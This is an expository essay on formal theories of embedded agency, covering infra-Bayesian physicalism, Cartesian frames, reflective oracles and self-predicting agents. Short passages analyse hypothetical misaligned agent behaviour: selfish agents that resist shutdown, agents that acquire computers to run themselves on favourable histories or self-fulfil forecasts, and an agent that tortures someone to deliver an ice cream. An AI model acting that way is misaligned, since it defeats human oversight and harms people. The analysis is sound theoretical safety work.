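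*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) replies to Chalmers that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton executing a program, regardless of what the system would have done in other circumstances. This claim is more modest than Putnam's. The bridge transform also blocks it if the match comes from the choice of labels. But a genuine recording still counts as running the program, so "running" a program here means little more than that the world contains the answer, as the 63 tiles contain the answer to 7 × 9. Anyone who thinks the process matters, for instance because a person's experience might depend on it, has to include programs that output the intermediate steps, which a world that displays only the final answer need not run.

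Triviality can still return. The 2021 transform never rules out that a program is running, so the agent can conclude only that it has no reason to think the rock runs WordStar. A finer description of the rock might always turn out to depend on the program.

A more serious problem arises when a hypothesis fixes a program's output with certainty, because the program then counts as running even in a world that contains only a rock. Whether the world runs 2 + 2 then seems to depend on what the agent knows, which is close to what Searle alleged. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the world, so once it has learned a fact, its memory is a physical record of that fact. They add that any other agent that knows the first agent to be a rational physicalist should agree that the record exists. They offer this reply as a suggestion and leave open whether two physicalist agents must always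 agree about what the world runs.

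## What a physicalist agent can value

In the Cartesian framework, rewards depend only on what the agent observes, but people care about many things they never see. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, which develops a Cartesian solution to this problem, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. She may never learn whether her donation saved anyone. Rewarding her for good news from Africa would give her a different goal, since she could achieve it by hiring someone to write her letters with made-up good news.

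### Why observations are a poor substitute

One workaround is to replace the unseen reward with its expected value given everything the agent has observed. This leaves expected utility unchanged, so a Bayesian agent makes the same choices. But the theory of learning no longer works. Suppose each pull of one lever saves a life on another continent, the other lever does nothing, and the agent sees no result either way. If the two levers are equally likely to be the useful one, each pull has an expected reward of 0.5. Every policy then scores 50 over 100 pulls, so its measured regret is zero. An agent that knew the right lever would have saved 100 people, so the true regret is 50.

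*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that a simple goal can become complicated when someone rewrites it in terms of observations, and that efficient learning usually depends on the goal having a simple structure.

Comparing the goals of two agents is harder still. Alice's utility function covers sequences of sights and sounds, and a robot's might cover sequences of sonar echoes, so nobody can say whether the two functions are the same. A designer could translate each of the robot's possible experiences into one of Alice's and have the robot maximise the utility that Alice's function assigns to the translated experience. But the robot would then try to have what appears to be the experience of a person enjoying herself, which, as Kosoy notes in a survey, is very different from a person having that experience.

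Another approach attaches utility to the agent's model of the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) does this so that agents have no reason to delude themselves by tampering with their own observations. The designer describes the objects that matter, and the agent looks for matching objects in the model it has learned. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes how this can fail when the agent's ontology, the set of things its model treats as existing, changes. If the agent replaces a model of particles with a model of fields, a utility function about particles no longer applies until somebody translates it. A utility function about percepts never needs translating, because the possible percepts stay the same, but using one brings back Alice's problem.

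### Hidden rewards

The essay on imperceptible rewards avoids translation by defining the state of the world as the way the world would respond to everything the agent might do from now on. If the world would always respond the same way in two states, they count as one. The reward is a function of this state, and the reward for a fifty-fifty mixture of two states must be the average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a coin toss between them.

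The essay proves that these are exactly the rewards an agent can estimate by experiment, using a procedure that is certain to end and whose score is correct on average. Running the experiment may reduce the reward. For example, an agent might use levers on the outside of a closed box to work a machine that makes paperclips inside. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery thrash about and ruins the paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips should look occasionally to learn which levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed, even though it can't then see the paperclips.

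There is also a regret bound for finite Markov decision processes without traps, if the experiments take a limited time on average. It covers a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight and can tell the metals apart by sight, but doesn't yet know which is heavier. It can't cover the two levers with no visible result, because no experiment reveals which lever is useful. The essay compares having such a goal to valuing an invisible being whose existence makes no difference to anything.

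If an agent observes the same blank signal forever after it dies, all deaths lead to the same state and have the same reward, so a bodyguard robot couldn't prefer dying while saving its client to dying in vain. One could fix this by supposing that the robot keeps watching as a ghost whose actions have no effect, but the essay calls this a very fragile construct.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a more general version called hidden rewards. The designer specifies a set of hidden states and some rules for how they change and what the agent observes in each, leaving the rest open in the infra-Bayesian way. The reward depends on the hidden state, and the agent's hypotheses fill in the missing rules. This allows almost any goal, but ruling out traps no longer guarantees that the agent can learn. The designer's choice of states can also restrict what the agent expects to see, even though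 how the world behaves doesn't depend on anyone's values. Kosoy has since found ways to construct many examples that avoid this restriction and still allow learning.

A Cartesian agent can care about malaria in Africa. But its hypotheses are still about its own actions and observations, and two agents with different sensors have no shared set of outcomes on which to compare their goals.

### Attaching value to computations

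Physicalist hypotheses include physical states, but each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms. If an agent values something physical, such as paperclips, every hypothesis about quantum fields would therefore need a rule for translating fields into paperclips, which is a bridge rule again. Kosoy and Appel point out that this would bring back the old problems. Once a hypothesis can refer to paperclips in a few bits, it takes few more to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. A simulator like Mu could also arrange its own universe so that a short rule finds the desired paperclips there.

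In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the loss depends only on the computational universe y and on α, the set of universes that the physical facts leave open. Concern for a stranger becomes concern about the program that corresponds to that stranger's life. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy suggests that an agent could also treat a whole society as a program and want the world to run one kind of society rather than another. A paperclip maximiser needs a model of physics in which "paperclip" is defined, and it wants the world to run that model with many paperclips in it.

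Since neither y nor α depends on anybody's sensors, all physicalist agents that consider the same programs have loss functions on the same domain. Alice and the robot have the same goal if their functions are equal. Whether they share a goal is therefore a well-defined question, though not an easy one, because someone still has to work out which function describes Alice. "Maximise Alice's happiness" is the same function whoever adopts it. "Maximise my own happiness" becomes a different function when the robot adopts it, because it refers to the agent's source code.

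### Converting a Cartesian loss

Kosoy and Appel describe how to construct a selfish agent, one that cares only about its own experiences. The construction starts with an ordinary Cartesian loss for each complete run.

1. List every history that the agent experiences, with its program running at each step along the way.
2. For each of these histories, find the worst complete run that begins with it.
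3. Take the smallest of these losses.

Suppose a robot watches a lamp three times and loses 1 for each red light. If it sees green, red, green, its loss is 1. The shorter history "green" has a loss of 2, because its worst continuation is two reds, but the recipe takes the smaller number. If something destroys the robot after the first green, its loss is 2, as though the remaining lights had both been red. If one copy of the robot dies after the first green while another goes on to see green, red, green, the loss is 1, because the recipe uses the loss of the best-off copy.

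A loss that depends on an unseen state, such as whether somebody has malaria, can be handled by adding a program that computes each state from the previous state, the agent's action and outside influences. A history then counts only if the world runs both this program and the agent's. Kosoy expects that hidden rewards may translate naturally into this form.

A goal need not involve the agent. Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change at each step by a fixed rule. Suppose an agent wants the grid to contain a glider (a small pattern that travels across it) at step 100. The loss is 0 if there is a glider at that step and 1 if there isn't. The relevant programs take a patch of cells and return the state of the middle cell some number of steps later. A cell's next state depends on a 3-by-3 patch, and its state two steps later depends on a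 5-by-5 patch.

The physicalist loss depends on which pieces of the grid's history the world computes. Each piece must include all the earlier cells on which its later cells depend, and the physical facts must establish that the later states follow from the earlier ones. For each piece, one fills in the rest of the grid's history in the way that gives the highest loss. The physicalist loss is the lowest of these results. If a laptop runs the game and a glider is still travelling at step 100, that piece of history guarantees a loss of 0 however one fills in the rest.

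Kosoy and Appel think the same method would work for an agent that wants diamonds, with a theory of physics in place of the rules of Life. The designer would have to choose whether to define diamond by its hardness and appearance or by its molecular structure. The two definitions might apply to the same stones in our universe but to different ones in another. Handling a theory of physics that involves chance was still an open problem in 2021.

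### The monotonicity principle

The 2021 theory can't express every goal. This is because its bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, and the agent judges every policy by its worst case.

Suppose an agent has a loss of 5 if the world runs a program that amounts to a person in pain, and 0 otherwise. The program is running on the agent's own computer. If the agent leaves it alone, the loss is 5. If the agent deletes it, the program might still be running somewhere else, perhaps in a structure smaller than anything physics has described, so the worst case is still 5 and the agent has no reason to delete it. If the loss is instead 5 unless the world runs a program that amounts to a happy person, running that program reduces the worst case from 5 to 0.

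Kosoy and Appel prove that any loss function gives the same results as one in which running more programs never increases the loss. They call this requirement the monotonicity principle. Wanting a program to run therefore affects what a physicalist agent does, but wanting it not to run has no effect.

Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Ignoring cases where the physical facts settle an output only partly, the world may run the agent on neither input, on one of them or on both. The principle requires four inequalities:

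- L(neither) ≥ L(red only)
- L(neither) ≥ L(green only)
- L(red only) ≥ L(both)
- L(green only) ≥ L(both)

An agent that likes red rooms and hates green ones would violate two of them. To see how it would behave, replace each of its losses with the largest loss among the cases where at least as much is running:

| Experiences that occur | Loss the designer intended | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
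| Neither | 3 | 10 |
| Red only | 0 | 6 |
| Green only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

In the last column, adding the green room never makes anything worse, so the agent makes no effort to avoid it.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and adding a copy of the agent can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about, and adding another world, however miserable, can never make things worse. Two such agents can't be exact opponents, since L and −L both obey the principle only if L is constant.

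People don't think this way, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. One critic describes an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent does it, because its worst case already includes the torture but not the ice cream.

Kosoy and Appel suggested that the damage might be limited in practice. An AI that served a person's values but obeyed the principle would clearly go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but a lot must already have gone wrong for it to face that choice. It might also go wrong by creating several separate worlds, some of them bad. They saw little reason for it to do that, except perhaps as a compromise between users, such as one that gives Alice a world in which terrible things happen to Bob. Kosoy has also argued that creating suffering uses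 up resources that could have created happiness. This defence is weak because it assumes the agent always has something better to do with the resources.

### Four responses

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel didn't know how to interpret the principle and listed four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible.

Perhaps perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but human beings are not perfect physicalists. Natural selection did not require them to be, and people took many centuries to stop thinking of their own minds as metaphysically special. If so, the theory would need an account of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. Such agents might have to predict, for instance, which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.

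Alternatively, the mathematics might be wrong. They already knew an easy way to avoid the principle: keeping only the results of the bridge transform in which as little as possible is running. But they expected this to interfere with learning, because more detailed hypotheses would no longer always give more definite conclusions.

Another suggestion is that an agent has never died before, so it can't be sure what follows death and should give some probability to an afterlife. Death would then rank above the worst outcome, and someone who seems to prefer death to suffering might be expecting something after it. This explains the behaviour, but it misdescribes people who are convinced that death is the end and would still choose it over endless pain.

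The remaining response is to accept the principle and its odd consequences as correct.

### The conservative bridge transform

The simple workaround turned out to be close to the one Ogren published in 2025, with mathematics by Kosoy. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now includes a note describing it as a seemingly satisfactory solution.

Ogren starts with *computationalist hypotheses*, which are beliefs about y and α that leave out physical states. They must meet two conditions, much like those of the original transform. First, as before, y must belong to α. Second, if the facts leave universes 1, 2 and 3 open and the hypothesis allows universe 1 to be correct, it must also allow each of universes 2 and 3 to be correct given the same facts. It can make universe 1 certain if the facts leave only universe 1 open. So the agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world has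 computed it.

These conditions don't require the agent to allow for extra programs running in the background. The original transform always adds that possibility, so Ogren replaces it with the *conservative bridge transform*. The new transform takes the result of the original and keeps only the contributions in which α is as large as the hypothesis permits. It then adds whatever the second condition requires, along with all mixtures and all smaller contributions, so that the result is again an ultracontribution. In effect, the agent assumes that a program isn't running unless the agent's hypothesis contains a reason why it must be.

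Suppose a machine's lamp is always on, whatever a certain program would output. The original transform leaves open whether the program is running, while the conservative transform implies that it isn't. With the conservative transform, an agent that dislikes a program can improve its situation by deleting it, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to consider only the best-off one. The revision also matters for the worry that an agent might simulate people in agony while thinking, because a physicalist agent could not object to such simulations under the monotonicity principle.

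The drawback is that learning something can reverse the agent's conclusions. Ogren gives an example with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about which universe is correct confidently concludes that the physical facts are compatible with both, so the program that would distinguish them isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain that universe 1 is correct, it confidently concludes that the facts are compatible only with universe 1, so the program is running. If the agent has a loss of 5 when the program runs, its expected loss rises from 0 to 5. Under the original transform, the ignorant agent would have allowed for both possibilities, and learning the output would only have narrowed them down.

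More physical detail can have the same effect. The machine with the constant lamp might store the program's output in a register. A hypothesis that describes only the lamp then implies that the program isn't running, but adding the register to the hypothesis implies that it is. Someone who knew only about the lamp would not normally conclude that nothing was happening inside the machine.

Whether this matters depends on how well such agents can learn, and no regret bounds existed for either version when Ogren wrote. Kosoy thinks that part of the monotonicity principle will survive in the theory of learning. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits the guarantees anyone could prove. The asymmetry seems to fit much better in the theory of learning than in the agent's values. An agent that can't rule out hidden suffering has an ordinary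 limit on its knowledge, and it doesn't have to treat visible suffering as acceptable because of that.

### When only computations matter

In both versions, physical things have no value of their own. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy says that under this view "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing". Filan tests this with a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical one, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. A physicalist agent can't prefer one of these worlds to the other. It also can't want chairs if the universe is classical and sofas if it is quantum.

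Kosoy finds this liberating, since it would be odd for people to care less about trees or their friends on learning that everything is made of strings rather than quarks. That is a good argument against caring about what the universe is ultimately made of, but it doesn't show that nothing physical matters. Someone who wants to save a particular forest may understand exactly what a simulated forest is and still not accept one in exchange. The view is more natural for people's welfare, at least for anyone who thinks that a mind consists in what a brain computes. But the bridge transform treats a recording as running the program it records, so a complete enough record of somebody's happy day would count as much as the day itself.

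A program also counts the same to a physicalist agent whether it runs today or in a thousand years. A designer who wants an agent to ignore the distant future might reward it only for what happens in its first few steps. A selfish physicalist agent could still spend centuries acquiring computers, then run its own program on whichever short histories it likes best. If its goal is to make accurate forecasts, it could run itself on inputs in which all its forecasts come true. Kosoy concludes that physicalist agents would be much less safe under AI alignment methods that don't involve learning what people value.

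## Other theories of embedded agents

Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives the agent no special place in the world, but its agents can value only computations. The Cartesian framework assumes a sharp boundary between agent and world, fixed channels across it, a policy that nothing can alter, and hypotheses about actions and observations. Other theories of embedded agents differ mainly in which of these assumptions they give up.

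### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring gave up all four. They built their theory of space-time embedded intelligence in stages, starting with an agent that chooses both an action and its next policy at each step. They then moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines what that policy actually is, so a repairman or a falling anvil can change it. Separate actions and observations become unnecessary, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. Until the last stage, a separate machine, possibly with unlimited computing power, runs the code. In the last stage the environment runs it, and so determines how much computing time the agent gets.

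The value of such an agent is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = sum over all πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

πₜ is a string of bits, the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t, although π usually denotes a policy. The function ρ gives the probability of each possible next string, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the starting string π₁ with the highest value among strings up to some maximum length. The maximum represents how much code the programmers are prepared to write. Without it, the best string might be infinitely long.

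AIXI's formula has a "max" for every later action. This one has only sums, because once the program starts, the environment does the rest.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The agent begins as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart. A starting square whose heart survives each step with probability 0.9 lasts 9 more steps on average, and one with probability 0.99 lasts 99, so the second is better. A good square may need to detect and dodge gliders, but nothing in it has to represent the goal of survival. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, or blend into its surroundings until no boundary is left.

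The theory yields few results about what a good agent does, because the formula ranks programs without describing them. To find out whether the best program explores, or trusts its memory, one would have to solve the formula, which requires knowing ρ, the term that stands for the universe we live in. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ. They also concede that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. Whether the best program reasons about itself likewise depends on what works in its environment.

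They do state one negative result about agents whose code is in the environment. No reward-seeking agent does at least as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment, because for each agent there is an environment that detects its code, gives it no reward and rewards all other agents.

On their account, only whoever writes π₁ makes a genuine choice, and the programmers are part of the environment. In effect, the formula describes a programmer who takes a single action and then watches. It can guide someone who is building a machine, but not a machine that is already running.

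### Many ways to divide one world

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, kept the division between agent and environment but dropped the idea that there is only one. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* starts from a set of possible worlds, seen from outside, and adds a first-person perspective on top. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a table of the worlds that result from each combination. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, uses this example:

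| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **Leave umbrella** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The rows are the agent's options and the columns are the environment's. An agent controls a fact if one of its rows makes the fact true in every column and another makes it false in every column. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains.

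The definition of observation requires only that an agent can make its choice depend on a fact, and doesn't mention sensors or signals. For any two of its options, the agent must also have the option of doing the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. The agent in the table can't observe the rain, because no row has an umbrella when it rains and no umbrella when it is sunny. Adding the rows "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny" makes the rain observable.

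It follows that an agent can never observe a fact it controls. If an agent that controls whether it takes an umbrella could also observe whether it does, it would have the option of taking the umbrella exactly when it leaves it behind, which is impossible. The definitions therefore exclude the kind of self-knowledge that caused trouble with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills.

The same four worlds also allow other divisions. Suppose that forecasts are always right and that someone decides in advance whether to follow them:

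| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the forecast** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Defy the forecast** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

This agent controls whether its equipment suits the weather, but no longer controls whether it has an umbrella. This frame is one of several, and none of them is the correct one. Swapping the rows and columns of the first table produces another, in which the weather is the agent and the traveller is the environment. If the traveller teams up with a rainmaker, the pair has four options and controls everything. A coarser description of the worlds records only whether the traveller gets wet. The traveller can then guarantee staying dry, but can't guarantee getting wet, because that takes rain.

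So frames have no unique boundary and no fixed channels, and the worlds in the table can be anything, including complete physical histories. They keep only free choice from the Cartesian picture, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats it as the most fundamental building block. If physics already determines that a robot will take the umbrella, a frame that lists only what is physically possible has a single row, and the robot controls nothing. To give the robot control, someone has to decide which physically impossible rows to include, which is the same problem of counterfactual choice.

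The basic definition also contains no probabilities, learning or goals. It is more a language for describing agents at different levels and combining them than a theory of how they should act. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) adds a dimension to the table for each additional agent, so two agents and an environment form a three-dimensional table.

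### Reflective oracles

Other theories begin with beliefs, and most of them modify AIXI. Because AIXI is uncomputable, it can't consider the hypothesis that it is playing against another AIXI. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) fixes this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

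The programs can also toss coins. A query consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. If a program may never produce an output, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either 0 or 1.

Random answers prevent the usual paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were less than 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer no, so q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1,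 also a contradiction. The only consistent value is q = 0.5, so the program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose action α has value 0.7 and β has value 0.4. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 0.5. The answer is yes, so the agent chooses α. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 0.5 and the oracle may give either answer, but then the two actions are equally good.

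An ideal Bayesian agent of this kind is therefore a program with access to the oracle. Its hypotheses cover every environment that such programs can compute, including environments that contain other agents like itself. Two equally powerful agents can then each have a grain of truth about the other.

### What the agents learn, and the oracle they share

In a repeated game whose rules everyone knows, Bayesian agents with a shared oracle end up close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain much by changing its policy alone. The 2016 paper had not stated or proved this result quite correctly, so Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

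If the agents don't know the game, a bad prior can make them play badly. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give both players dogmatic priors, under which any departure from a set routine leads to zero reward forever. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its routine, but neither does because each expects a change to end its rewards.

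Thompson sampling avoids this, because an agent that acts on randomly drawn hypotheses keeps exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use it, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each agent is playing within that margin of its best response goes to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents do not initially know that other players exist. The agents do not need to learn what would have happened in situations they never reach.

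No computer can be a reflective oracle, but a program can produce guesses that converge to such an oracle's answers. Nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are at any time.

The main objection is that all the agents must use the same oracle, and there are many to choose from. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and want to keep to the same side. Each might correctly predict that the other will keep left under one oracle, and right under another. If they consult different oracles, each is confident in a wrong prediction, and they crash. The choice of a shared oracle therefore settles part of what the drivers were supposed to work out by reasoning about each other.

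Wyeth and colleagues concede that this critical assumption is hard to justify. They suggest it might make sense for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is much more natural for one agent that predicts itself.

The equilibria can also depend on exact ties. An agent playing matching pennies has a reason to randomise only if it values heads and tails exactly equally. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that if one adds tiny random amounts to the payoffs, such agents almost never learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow such arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection but makes the result look fragile.

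These agents are still Cartesian in all four respects. The oracle allows their environments to contain minds as powerful as their own, but each agent's channels are fixed, and it plans as if nothing could change its policy.

### Predicting one's own later actions

The obvious next step is to let an agent with an oracle predict itself. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. The question is slightly odd because every agent in a computable universe has limited power, and Wyeth acknowledges the risk of constructing a "theory of nothing". But whether the environment corrupts an agent's code depends little on how fast the agent thinks, so it may help to study corruption and limited computing power separately.

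Wyeth's agent has a single belief ξ about the whole sequence of actions and observations, from a simplicity prior over programs with access to a reflective oracle. At each step it chooses

aₜ = argmax over a of E_ξ[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | hₜ, a],

the action after which it expects the highest total reward, with γ again giving the weight of each step. Wyeth calls this rule action evidential decision theory, or AEDT. The agent chooses only its present action and predicts its later ones, as it would predict the weather.

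Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, which has no hypothesis that correctly describes its own actions. With a reflective oracle, Wyeth's agent has a correct description of itself among its hypotheses. Its predictions therefore converge to the truth along the path it actually takes, as long as the rest of its world is also computable with the oracle.

This helps when the agent can be damaged. Suppose a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn that it behaves badly there and stay out. In the earlier example of the switch that makes a robot choose at random, Wyeth's agent could learn to leave the switch alone if it had already experienced short spells of random behaviour. But unlike the version of AIXI that recomputes its past choices, it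 doesn't compensate for a fault that always swaps two of its actions.

An agent that predicts itself may also fail to trust itself. Wyeth gives the example of an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island but could also choose to sink after jumping in. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.8 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it would sink with probability 0.3, jumping is worth only 0.7, so it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned all its later actions would plan to swim, but it would also walk into the radiation.

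Wyeth's main theorem was meant to show when this problem disappears. It stated that an agent behaves nearly optimally if it is nearly certain of the true environment and of following its own rule. Wyeth has since added a note that the proof is broken and that the theorem is probably false as stated, because the agent may undervalue actions it never takes. In the island example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its rule, and the rule is to stay. Jumping would contradict that 99%, so what the agent expects to happen if it jumps depends only on the remaining 1% of its belief. That 1% could contain any expectation, including that the agent sinks.

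Some smaller results still stand. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI, a similar agent with separate beliefs about its own policy and its environment, is among its own hypotheses if both beliefs use the same oracle. Wyeth also argues that one joint belief and two separate ones assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor, so it makes little difference which the agent starts with. Because ξ gives every finite history a positive probability, the agent never divides zero by zero when it considers an action it is sure not to take. It is still an open question what happens when that probability becomes extremely small.

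### Universes that contain the agent

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published a few months later, Meulemans and colleagues develop a similar idea for several agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent's own behaviour together with everything around it. Since the agent is uncertain which universe it is in, its actions are evidence about the rest of the world, particularly other agents.

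This changes what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent expects the other player to make the same choice with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has an expected payoff of p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Against an exact copy, p is 1, so the agent cooperates.

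Standard game theory recommends defection even then, since each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Defenders of that view argue that the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy to do anything. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, so anyone who rejects evidential reasoning will dispute their advice, though not their predictions.

The simplicity prior leads the agent to expect some similarity between itself and other agents. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to run the program twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior of this kind, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. The amount depends on the case, and the agent still has to learn whether another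 player is a copy of it or an unrelated agent.

Their main theorem is that if every agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agents' play converges towards a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each agent acts nearly optimally given its beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. These beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. For example, an agent might defect forever because it wrongly believes that the other player would not cooperate if it did. Under further conditions, the agents converge towards an *embedded equilibrium*, which depends on how similar they really are.

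Meulemans and colleagues construct a *Reflective Universal Inductor*, an alternative to the reflective oracle, to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. This prediction method can consistently describe universes whose inhabitants use the same method. They prove that it exists, which gives the theory a firmer foundation than Wyeth's broken theorem, but the theory still depends on a shared device.

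Both theories drop the assumption that the agent's policy can't be altered, and they loosen the boundary between agent and environment, since the agent also predicts its own behaviour. But the agent is still predicting a sequence of its own actions and observations, so a hypothesis that describes a whole physical world still needs a bridge rule to extract that sequence, and the problems of the towel and the simulator remain. Neither theory addresses the computation that thinking requires, and Wyeth remarks that an agent with AIXI's computing power would have no use for a calculator.

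### The Cartesian cut in language-model agents

Engineers have recently begun to use the word "Cartesian" in another sense. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to AI agents in which a language model produces text and a separate program, the runtime, turns that text into actions. For example, if the model writes a command to search the web, the runtime carries it out and adds the results to the model's next input. The runtime also stores memories, enforces permissions and controls when the agent retries or stops.

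In *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the "cut" is the boundary between the model and the runtime. It lets developers log what passes through it and restrict which tools the model may use. But all the information the model needs about the state of the system has to pass through a narrow channel of text, and small changes in format can noticeably change the model's behaviour. The paper contrasts this design with brains, where prediction and control are closely connected, and explicitly disclaims any metaphysical meaning.

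This cut is inside the system, whereas the boundary in AIXI separates the whole agent from its world. A system can have either one without the other. A robot controlled by a single neural network has no such cut, but its hypotheses could still be entirely about motor commands and camera images. A model connected to a runtime has the cut, but it could in principle reason about the computer that runs them both.

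### What each theory gives up

The table compares the theories on the four assumptions, with AIXI for reference. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no boundary and no privileged observations in its hypotheses, but it identifies the agent with a fixed program with fixed sets of inputs and outputs. If something rewrites the code, the world is then running a different agent.

| Theory | Sharp boundary | Fixed channels | Unalterable policy | Hypotheses about actions and observations |
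|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Cartesian frames | Many possible boundaries | Dropped | Not addressed | Dropped |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| AEDT with a reflective oracle | Loosened | Kept | Dropped | Kept, with actions also predicted |
| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | Loosened | Kept | Dropped | Kept, with actions also predicted |
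| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Dropped | Kept as the program's inputs and outputs | Kept, but the world may stop running the program | Dropped |

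## Why the Cartesian case is worked out first

The Cartesian framework has well-known faults, but much of the mathematics of agents still concerns Cartesian agents. Even Kosoy, who helped to invent infra-Bayesian physicalism, recommends starting some problems in the Cartesian setting. The case for this order of study has four premises:

1. Research should begin with the simplest model and leave it only when people understand it well and it is clearly inadequate.
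2. Limited computation, traps and nonrealizability already cause trouble for Cartesian agents, so theorists can study them there, one at a time.
3. The Cartesian setting has an ideal agent and a large body of theorems about learning.
4. Results about Cartesian agents carry over to physicalist ones.

Without the last premise, the others show only that Cartesian agents are convenient to study.

### Starting with the simplest model

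Kosoy states this rule in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* to defend a different simplification, modeling a person as a single agent with fixed goals. A person may consist of several agents with conflicting aims, or may have preferences that change over time, as when someone sets an alarm for six and then switches it off. Kosoy would adopt a more complicated model only once the simple one was well understood and clearly inadequate. The complications might prove unnecessary, since a person's parts could cooperate so well that they behave as one agent.

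The rule is awkward to apply to the Cartesian model, which is clearly inadequate but not yet well understood. Kosoy lists Cartesian privilege among its key problems. The model also still lacks a prior that is both rich enough for the real world and feasible to compute with, and a general account of learning in the presence of traps. Taken literally, the rule would have required Kosoy and Appel to put off physicalism in 2021. Kosoy doesn't take it so literally, and encourages researchers to work on many of these problems in parallel. The rule therefore supports starting with the Cartesian case, but not finishing it before anyone looks at the physicalist one.

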